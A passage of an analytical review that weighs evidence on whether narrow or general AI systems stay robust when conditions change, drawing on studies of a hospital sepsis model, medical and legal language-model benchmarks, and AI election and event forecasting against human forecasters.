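Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software covers about half of all patients in the United States, released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which was a regression formula, among the narrowest kinds of machine learning.

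Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's own figures as 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. About one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Doctors had failed to give timely treatment to only 183 of the patients the model caught, and an alarm is most useful for such patients.

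Distribution shift does not explain the whole gap. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and the Michigan team by clinical criteria, so they were partly measuring different things. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

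*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

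Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trains on a clinical definition of sepsis and on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems.

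| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version outperformed it at every site. The second version's performance still varied between sites. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres, where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict. The alarm threshold also differed widely between sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alarms.

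Disease prevalence alone can change how often an alarm is correct. At MetroHealth the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the visits studied there, so about one in five flagged patients had it. In a hospital with Oregon's rate of 6.4%, about half of the patients flagged by a model with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have sepsis.

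The second version is good evidence that engineering can improve a narrow medical tool. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because all four sites had first retrained the model on their own patients, and the study could not show how it would have performed without retraining. Retraining helps only with differences that appear in a hospital's old records. The model also could not give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded up to 30% of sepsis patients at one site.

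### Changing the question but not the medicine

Language models now do very well on medical examinations. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on 793 questions from Japan's national examination, and all four scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Researchers alter the questions to find out whether such scores depend on familiar wording.

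In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard collection of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", without changing the patient or the illness. A clinician checked each question and kept the 68 for which the new option was clearly correct.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
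|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's running text assigns the three middle drops differently, with 33.8 for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o.)

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost much less accuracy than the others. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns, which is probably true, but the test exaggerates the problem. "None of the other answers" was correct in all 68 altered questions, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100% without any medical knowledge. A model that had learned from ordinary exams that this option is usually wrong would do badly for a reason that has little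 to do with patients. The study also gives no scores for doctors on the altered questions. Still, doctors sometimes have to notice that none of the obvious diagnoses fits, and a model that always picks the closest one would be dangerous.

Nobody seems to have published a retest of these questions on newer models. Other groups have tested GPT-5 and models of its generation on altered questions, with mixed results. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image. Without it, the model still scored 37.7%, compared with 20% for guessing, so it was getting some answers from patterns in the test. Shuffling the options lowered that score to 32.0%. With the image present, however, shuffling raised the score to 70.9%. These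 patterns apparently matter most when the model lacks the information it needs.

A harder test replaced the image with one that made a different option correct, so a good doctor would change their answer. On 40 such questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may simply have been harder to read, but a drop of more than 30 points suggests that the models often kept to the answer that the text suggested.

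A model's robustness can evidently vary from one part of medicine to another. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) varied how patients' stories were told to GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When a story contained a contradiction, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in 9 of 40 cases, and in five of those the other three models all stayed correct. But all four models were equally robust when deciding which problem was most urgent, changing their answers only about 5% of the time.

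New cases avoid some of the problems with altered questions. *LiveClin* (2026) tested models on cases designed to stay out of their training data, and gave 100 of the cases to doctors as well. GPT-5 and o3 slightly outscored attending physicians but not the more senior chief physicians. A model that had only memorised old examinations would be very unlikely to score this well. *LiveClin* also found that newer and larger models were not always better at clinical reasoning.

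### General models against medical ones

Comparisons between general and specialist models come closest to testing claim (a), that robustness within one field requires general intelligence. If the claim is right, specialists should do well on familiar cases but worse than general models on unfamiliar ones. However, most "medical" language models are general models with extra medical training. MedGemma, for example, is a version of Google's general model Gemma 3. Such a model is much less narrow than the sepsis formula, so its successes are only weak evidence against claim (a).

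On ordinary medical text, the extra training often makes little difference. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on text from real clinical practice and found that most medical versions did worse than their general counterparts. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests whether models can judge the quality of medical research, MedGemma and Gemma 3 did about equally well. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5%, against 80.2% for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat nearly all the general models at sorting cases into specific disorders, but it scored 81.7% on planning a patient's care, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) itself still recommends large general models for the best broad performance.

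The fairest comparison on unfamiliar cases is between models of the same design and similar size. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP and other general models with their medical counterparts on X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides and eye scans. Without further training, the medical models were about 7 points more accurate at answering questions about images. They were also slightly better at diagnosis, but that difference could have been due to chance.

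Zhong and colleagues then gave both kinds of model light training on types of image that were rare or absent in the specialists' original training. After this, the general models scored about 6 points higher than the specialists on questions. Their AUC in diagnosis was about 0.05 higher, though this too could have been chance. The result fits claim (a), but it concerns learning more than robustness, because both kinds of model trained on the new types of image before the test. One exception was LLaVA-Med, a specialist that did well on an unfamiliar kind of eye scan without any such training. The study did not test changes of scanner, hospital or population separately.

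Two harder tests used deliberately misleading cases. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots, which normally raises the worry of bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain. Five doctors averaged 66%. The best general models, from 2024 and early 2025, scored about 50%, and the specialist models Medalpaca and Meditron scored close to zero. Guessing would have given around 20%, so the specialists must have failed to produce usable answers, and Kim and colleagues describe their reasoning as irrelevant to the question. The specialists did fail under unfamiliar conditions, but they were older and mostly smaller models, so the result is weak evidence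 about the effect of medical training itself.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of nearly identical cases. The second case in each pair contains different key evidence, which changes the diagnosis. The last column below is the second column divided by the first, and shows how often a model that solved the original case also solved the altered one.

| Model | Solved the original | Solved both | Both, as a share of originals solved |
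|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (general) | 54.3% | 15.8% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 53.6% | 11.0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (general) | 42.1% | 12.4% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B (general) | 40.3% | 11.9% | 29% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.9% | 11.7% | 29% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B with a structured procedure | 55.5% | 19.9% | 36% |
| The same, plus training cases | 69.5% | 24.2% | 35% |

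GPT-5 solved more cases of both kinds than MedGemma, but both models kept the same share of their successes when the evidence changed. GPT-5 was therefore more accurate but not proportionally more robust, much as Miller and colleagues had found with image classifiers. Medical training didn't help either, and the medically trained Baichuan did worse than every general model in the table.

The structured procedure did best. It makes Qwen3-32B, a fairly small general model, list several possible diagnoses, look up evidence that would distinguish them, and penalise any diagnosis whose expected signs are missing. With this procedure, the model beat GPT-5 even before training on any cases. Training then raised its accuracy a good deal but did not raise the share of that accuracy it kept, so the cases mostly taught it the ordinary version of the task. This supports the view that built-in structure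 can improve robustness, although the structure here works by directing a general language model.

The low scores should be read with caution because some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous cases. Chen and colleagues started from computer-generated patients and chose original cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. However, doctors who reviewed a sample approved 96% of the pairs.

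### A specialist tool that won

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American clinicians compared answers to real questions from patient care without knowing which system had written each answer. They rated OpenEvidence, a tool built for doctors, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and the quality of its sources.

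The study cites an earlier comparison that found general tools better than specialised ones, including OpenEvidence. Zhong and colleagues also cite work by Vishwanath and colleagues in which general models beat clinical tools. Different questions, newer versions or different judges could all explain the disagreement. The choice of judge matters, because when general models graded the answers, their rankings often differed from the clinicians'. Better instructions might also have improved the general models' answers.

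OpenEvidence's win shows that a product designed for one field can serve that field better than a more general one, probably in large part because of its makers' engineering. This is consistent with Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem that a specialist can beat even an ideal generalist if it has relevant information that the generalist lacks. But the study used ordinary questions from working doctors, so it did not test how well either kind of system performs when conditions change.

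### When members of the public ask

In all these tests, researchers or doctors questioned the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied what happens when ordinary people do. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home.

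| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, whichever model they had used. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants with a chatbot chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

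The table shows that much of the information was lost in conversation. A model that read the whole scenario almost always named a relevant condition, but in conversation it did so only about two thirds of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important facts. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the signs of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

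The second loss came at the end, when participants had to choose among the conditions the models had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results in a given scenario did not predict real people's results. A developer who tested a chatbot only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

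### Would a more general model have helped?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. Newer models would probably do better when working through the scenarios alone, especially at choosing what to do, which even GPT-4o got wrong more than a third of the time. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains would carry over to real users. Their results give some reason to doubt it, since Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often when working alone, but Command R+, which did worst alone, mentioned one most often in conversation. This is weak evidence, because the trial tested only three models.

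Still, much of the missing skill looks like part of general intelligence. A good doctor knows that a frightened patient may not mention the stiff neck, so they ask about it and then make clear which possibility matters most. This requires understanding people as well as disease. A model that gets perfect examination scores but doesn't ask such questions has narrower abilities than its scores suggest, so its failure with the public is poor evidence against claim (c), that general intelligence brings robustness.

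The trial is also poor evidence for claim (a), because a narrower remedy might work. A fixed list of questions for each complaint would bring out many of the missing symptoms, and a simple rule could put the most dangerous possibility first. The trial didn't test a chatbot with these features, so it can't show whether a general model would have done better than a well-designed questionnaire.

Participants also caused some of the failure. One held back information to test the chatbot, and others ignored correct suggestions. Medical training does not remove this problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors diagnosed only slightly better with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

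## Evidence from law

In law, the right answer to a question can change on a published date. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant could object to an eviction notice only in a letter signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) turned this change, an example of concept shift, into a test question for language models.

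In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cited at least one provision that has since changed or lost force. The share was 67% for Supreme Court decisions.

Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the events happened, so a legal AI system has to learn new rules without losing the old ones. In another of Prior and colleagues' questions, a German policeman orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but a rule that took effect on 24 August that year would have allowed it.

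In common-law countries such as the United States, judges also change the law by overruling a precedent, which means that courts should no longer follow that earlier decision. The text of the old decision doesn't show that it was overruled, so lawyers pay for "citators", services that flag cases whose authority has weakened. The law also varies by place. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys an online membership. In China and Germany, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

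### Rules with no settled answer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty about whether a rule applies in borderline cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may be unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart thought lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and that a judge facing an unforeseen one must make a choice that existing law does not settle. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole.

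If Hart was right, some new cases have no correct answer until a court gives one, so accuracy on them is undefined. A system could still do well by recognising that the question is open and setting out the arguments on each side. If Dworkin was right, a correct answer exists, but lawyers have no agreed way to check it.

Researchers usually take the court's decision as the correct answer, but courts are an imperfect standard. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal. The Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues use, gives at most 4 points out of 10 to an answer that disagrees with the court, however good its reasoning. Most tests of distribution shift avoid the problem by using rule changes with clear consequences, so they cover the settled part of the law.

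### Classifiers trained on older laws

Before chatbots, researchers studied legal change with narrow classifiers. In *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022) trained a small language model to sort 36,500 British laws into 18 subjects, such as health care and finance. They measured F1, which combines the share of assigned subjects that are correct with the share of correct subjects that the model finds. The model scored 89.3% when they divided the laws into training and test sets at random, but 80.4% when they trained it on laws from 1975 to 2002 and tested it on laws from 2008 to 2018. On European Union laws, switching from a random to a chronological split lowered the score from 86.8% to 79.3%.

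Better training methods helped mostly with rare subjects. On a finer list of 69 subjects, a method that discourages reliance on a few dominant features raised the average score per subject from 36.6% to 59.8%. The overall score, in which common subjects count for more, rose only from 66.7% to 70.0%. Better training can therefore make a narrow legal classifier more robust, but sorting laws by subject is much easier than working out what they require.

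### Recognising an overruled precedent

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of cases in which the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled one or more of its own precedents. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked which cases it overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named all of them.

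| Model | All 236 pairs | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 64.7% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 35.3% | 53.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 17.6% | 24.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

The two best models had almost the same overall accuracy, but GPT-5 did much worse on old cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to training on mostly modern legal writing. Models may also remember well-known recent overrulings, which would raise their scores in the last column without requiring any reading skill. The first period has only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35.3% means six correct answers.

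The researchers also asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "unknown" 131 times and GPT-5 wrongly said no 55 times. Out-of-date knowledge cannot explain these errors, because the researchers gave the models the decision. But all the models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

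### Choosing between old and new law

China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old law and half under the new. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases. The score was the number of provisions the model got right, including the version, divided by the total number chosen by the model, the court or both.

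Every model scored above 0.70 when the new law governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. Most errors came from applying the Civil Code where an older statute governed. The models hardly ever departed from favouring the new law, even when the old law governed. Favouring the new law would be a sensible guess if it governed most of the disputes a model was given.

The models had most of the knowledge they needed. In separate quizzes, they identified which version a provision came from at least 88% of the time, and all scored above 80% on the rules for when each version applies. Huang and colleagues then added a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively. GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases rose from 0.24 to 0.42 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from below 0.15 to 0.47, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.11.

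General ability also predicted success better with the reminder, which raised the correlation between old-law scores and scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 0.19 to 0.70. The stronger models apparently had an ability that they did not use until someone told them what to check.

A small Indian study found the opposite bias. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on two settled parts of contract law, but only seven of ten on a statute amended in 2018 and related recent cases. The models tended to repeat the reasoning that had applied before the amendment. The amendment was years old by then, so GPT-5.2 had very probably seen it in training, but it may have seen far more text about the earlier law. Ten questions are too few to establish this.

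### The same facts in three legal systems

*CrossLex* contains 6,149 multiple-choice questions about 385 sets of facts, each judged under the laws of China, California and Germany. In the easiest task, the model picks the result for one named jurisdiction. In the second, it picks an option that gives the results for all three. In the hardest, it matches each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a larger list.

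| Model | One jurisdiction | Combined option | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models know the rules but confuse which jurisdiction they belong to. For GPT-5.6, their figures suggest another explanation. It matched China correctly in 47.6% of cases, California in 46.6% and Germany in 50.7%, barely more often than it matched all three. So it must have got all three wrong in at least 42% of cases, whereas a model that had only swapped two jurisdictions' rules would usually still get the third right. The researchers also kept only questions for which three models, including GPT-5.5, agreed on the answer. GPT-5.6 may therefore have misunderstood the task or given answers in the wrong format.

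That filter probably also removed many open-textured questions, which helps explain the near-perfect scores on the easier tasks. The models were weaker at citing legal authorities. On questions about a single jurisdiction, Claude Opus 4.8's citations had an F1 of only 60.6% against the correct sources.

Law-school examinations test a wider range of skills. *LEXam* (2025) covers Swiss, European and international law and includes questions that require long written answers. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reports that *LEXam* has 7,537 questions from 340 examinations, and that models do much worse on questions that require several steps of reasoning. But *LEXam* does not test the same facts under different legal systems, so if models score lower on one legal system than another, its examinations may simply have been harder.

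### Legal products and general chatbots

Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives relevant passages to a language model. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford study, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although less often than GPT-4. Some companies had advertised such tools as free of invented citations.

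The advantage over general chatbots later became small, at least on one test. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT, three legal products and human lawyers on 200 questions about American law. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of one another. A WindPress press release, *Vals Legal AI Report Establishes Alexi as a Leading Legal AI Platform*, reports that one of them, Alexi, was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%. The market leaders did not take part, and the AI products had trouble with questions involving several jurisdictions.

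The evidence on invented citations is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But when Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested newer models on Thai law without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. A small open model did worst of the 33 tested, inventing 53% of its citations. The two results need not conflict, because models may recall sections of statutes more easily than individual court cases.

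### What retrieval can fix

Prior and colleagues tested retrieval on 312 questions about German law. A simple program takes the date from the question and discards every version of a statute that was not in force on that date. The model identifies the relevant statute, a search finds the closest passages in it, and the model answers from those. The table shows how often the models reached the right result on questions whose answers depend on one changed provision.

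| Model and type of question | No search | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, law changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after training | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2, older law governs | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law governs | 35% | 64% | 79% |

The first column understates the models' knowledge, because they were instructed to answer only from the texts provided, although there were none, and to refuse if the information was insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of 113 questions. Still, even a very capable model cannot work out the wording of a statute passed after its training, and here a narrow remedy supplied that wording. Ordinary web search was less dependable. It worked better for recent events than for older ones, probably because it tends to return the current law.

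*NitiBench+* shows how far models still fall short when they have the right legal text. It scores their answers out of 10 on 500 questions from Thai court decisions. Each model answers first without search, then with a tool that searches the law in force at the time, and finally with the exact sections the court relied on.

| Model | No search | Search | Court's sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
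| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.08 | 4.80 | 5.89 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 2.91 | 5.43 | 6.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

Search raised DeepSeek's score by 2.6 points but didn't help Qwen3-8B, which never used the tool. But Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher without any legal text than DeepSeek did with exactly the right sections, so most of the remaining difference must come from how well the models apply the law to the facts. Legal training improved GLM's ability to search for the law and apply it, but not to recall it. The same kind of training apparently stopped another model, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, from searching at all.

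The test may favour the leading models. The court decisions are public, so these models may have seen some in training. A Claude model also drafted the questions, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded the answers.

General ability predicted legal performance only roughly. Across 13 models, the rank correlation between a general intelligence index and legal scores with search was 0.67, but among the eight models that ranked highest on the index it was only 0.19. Eight models are too few to establish that the relation disappears among the best models.

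Thirteen open models scored 0.45 points lower on average when they were given the current text of an amended law, instead of the version the court had used, and the amendment had changed the relevant rule. Their scores did not fall when the amendment had changed only the wording. The stronger models generally lost the most from outdated or missing text, probably because they relied more on the text they had. Correct retrieval can therefore matter more for stronger models.

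Retrieval solves the problem of out-of-date knowledge when the system can identify the relevant date and jurisdiction. In Prior and colleagues' questions, the program can read the date from the text. A real dispute may involve a loan guarantee from 2016, a default in 2020 and a trial in 2023, and deciding which date counts is itself a legal question. When no court has answered an open-textured question, retrieval can find the rule and similar cases but not the answer. All the retrieval systems here also rely on a general language model to interpret what they find, so their success is not evidence that a narrow system could do the whole task.

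## Evidence from politics

Politics offers few repeated cases to learn from. Researchers could test a sepsis alarm on tens of thousands of hospital stays, but Americans have elected a president only 60 times, and only 20 times since the Second World War. The cases also change. Parties split, merge and trade voters, and a program trained on British manifestos from 2010 would have no examples of the word "Brexit". The causes of an election result can come from anywhere in society, and voters can change their plans after reading a forecast.

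### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues used the name "performative prediction" for predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the result as a distribution shift that the model causes once people use it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the example of an election forecast that affects turnout.

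Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 90% minus half of the chance a famous forecaster publishes, because a confident forecast keeps supporters at home. If the forecaster publishes 90%, the real chance falls to 45%. Only a forecast of 60%, the solution to p = 0.9 − 0.5p, is still right after publication. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that forecasts that stay right after publication can exist. Finding one requires knowing how people will react to it, and records of elections without a famous forecaster would not show that.

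*Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that an influential forecaster can also become accurate by steering people towards the predicted outcome. The forecaster's high accuracy would then reflect their influence as much as their understanding.

### Reading political texts

Sorting political texts by topic is much easier than forecasting, and narrow systems can do it under a moderate shift. In *Cross-Domain Topic Classification for Political Texts*, Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli (2023) trained a simple classifier on the words and phrases in manifestos, which set out a party's programme, then used it on parliamentary speeches, which are statements by individual politicians. They labelled a sample of speeches to check the results and found that the classifier assigned topics accurately, although its accuracy varied substantially by topic.

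In a follow-up, *Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models*, language models trained further on just 10% of a small set of labelled speeches beat the classifier trained on the much larger set of manifestos. With 70% of the labelled speeches, they beat it by 27%. The follow-up changed both the model and the source of the labels, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from broad knowledge of language. Still, a researcher who can label a few speeches should probably do so.

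*ChronoCulture* (2026) tested whether language models can track changes in public opinion by comparing their predictions with surveys from many countries and periods. When attitudes had shifted strongly, the predictions moved in the right direction in 94% of cases about family. On democracy and political engagement, social inequality and work, the figure was only 45% to 52%. In another 34% to 51% of cases on these subjects, the prediction did not move at all, so most errors came from missing the change rather than getting its direction wrong.

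On World Values Survey questions where attitudes were stable, models were 71% accurate for Western countries and 73% for Sub-Saharan Africa. When attitudes shifted strongly, their predictions moved in the right direction about three quarters of the time for Western countries but only 43% for Sub-Saharan Africa. A test at a single date would have missed this gap. The training data probably contained far more about changes of opinion in the West. The result resembles the legal tests in which models had learned both versions of a statute but kept applying the same one.

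### Scoring forecasts

All these texts and surveys existed before the tests, so the models might have seen some of them in training. Forecasting future events avoids this problem because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its prediction. Some researchers instead ask models about past events and tell them to ignore what happened next. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, warns that models cannot disregard what they learned in training. Search results can also give away the answer.

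A forecaster gives a probability, and the organisers score it once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares its best bots with its best human forecasters by a different formula:

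100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ humans' probability for it).

If the bots gave the winner of an election a 60% chance and the humans gave 66%, the bots score about −9.5. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the humans' (for example, 41% where the humans gave 50%).

### Bots against professionals

Each season Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on one set of questions, combines their forecasts on a second set, and compares the result with the combined forecasts of ten professionals. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores since 2024.

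| Season | Bots' average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference is a statistical tie, which does not prove that the teams were equal. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, the professionals also took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

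*FutureEval Spring Results* gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points for spring 2026, down from 8.6 a year earlier, although the number of questions had hardly changed. The two teams' forecasts must therefore have become much more similar. One reason may be that the professionals now use language models too, in which case the contest partly compares AI with people who use it.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, and that no AI had won the contest before. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the open contest as having about fifty questions, such as who will win the elections in Nepal and whether the United States will attack Iran. With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, luck strongly affects who comes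 first, so Wilson's comparison is better evidence of average skill.

### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. One of these systems, from the company Cassi, ranked above them on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

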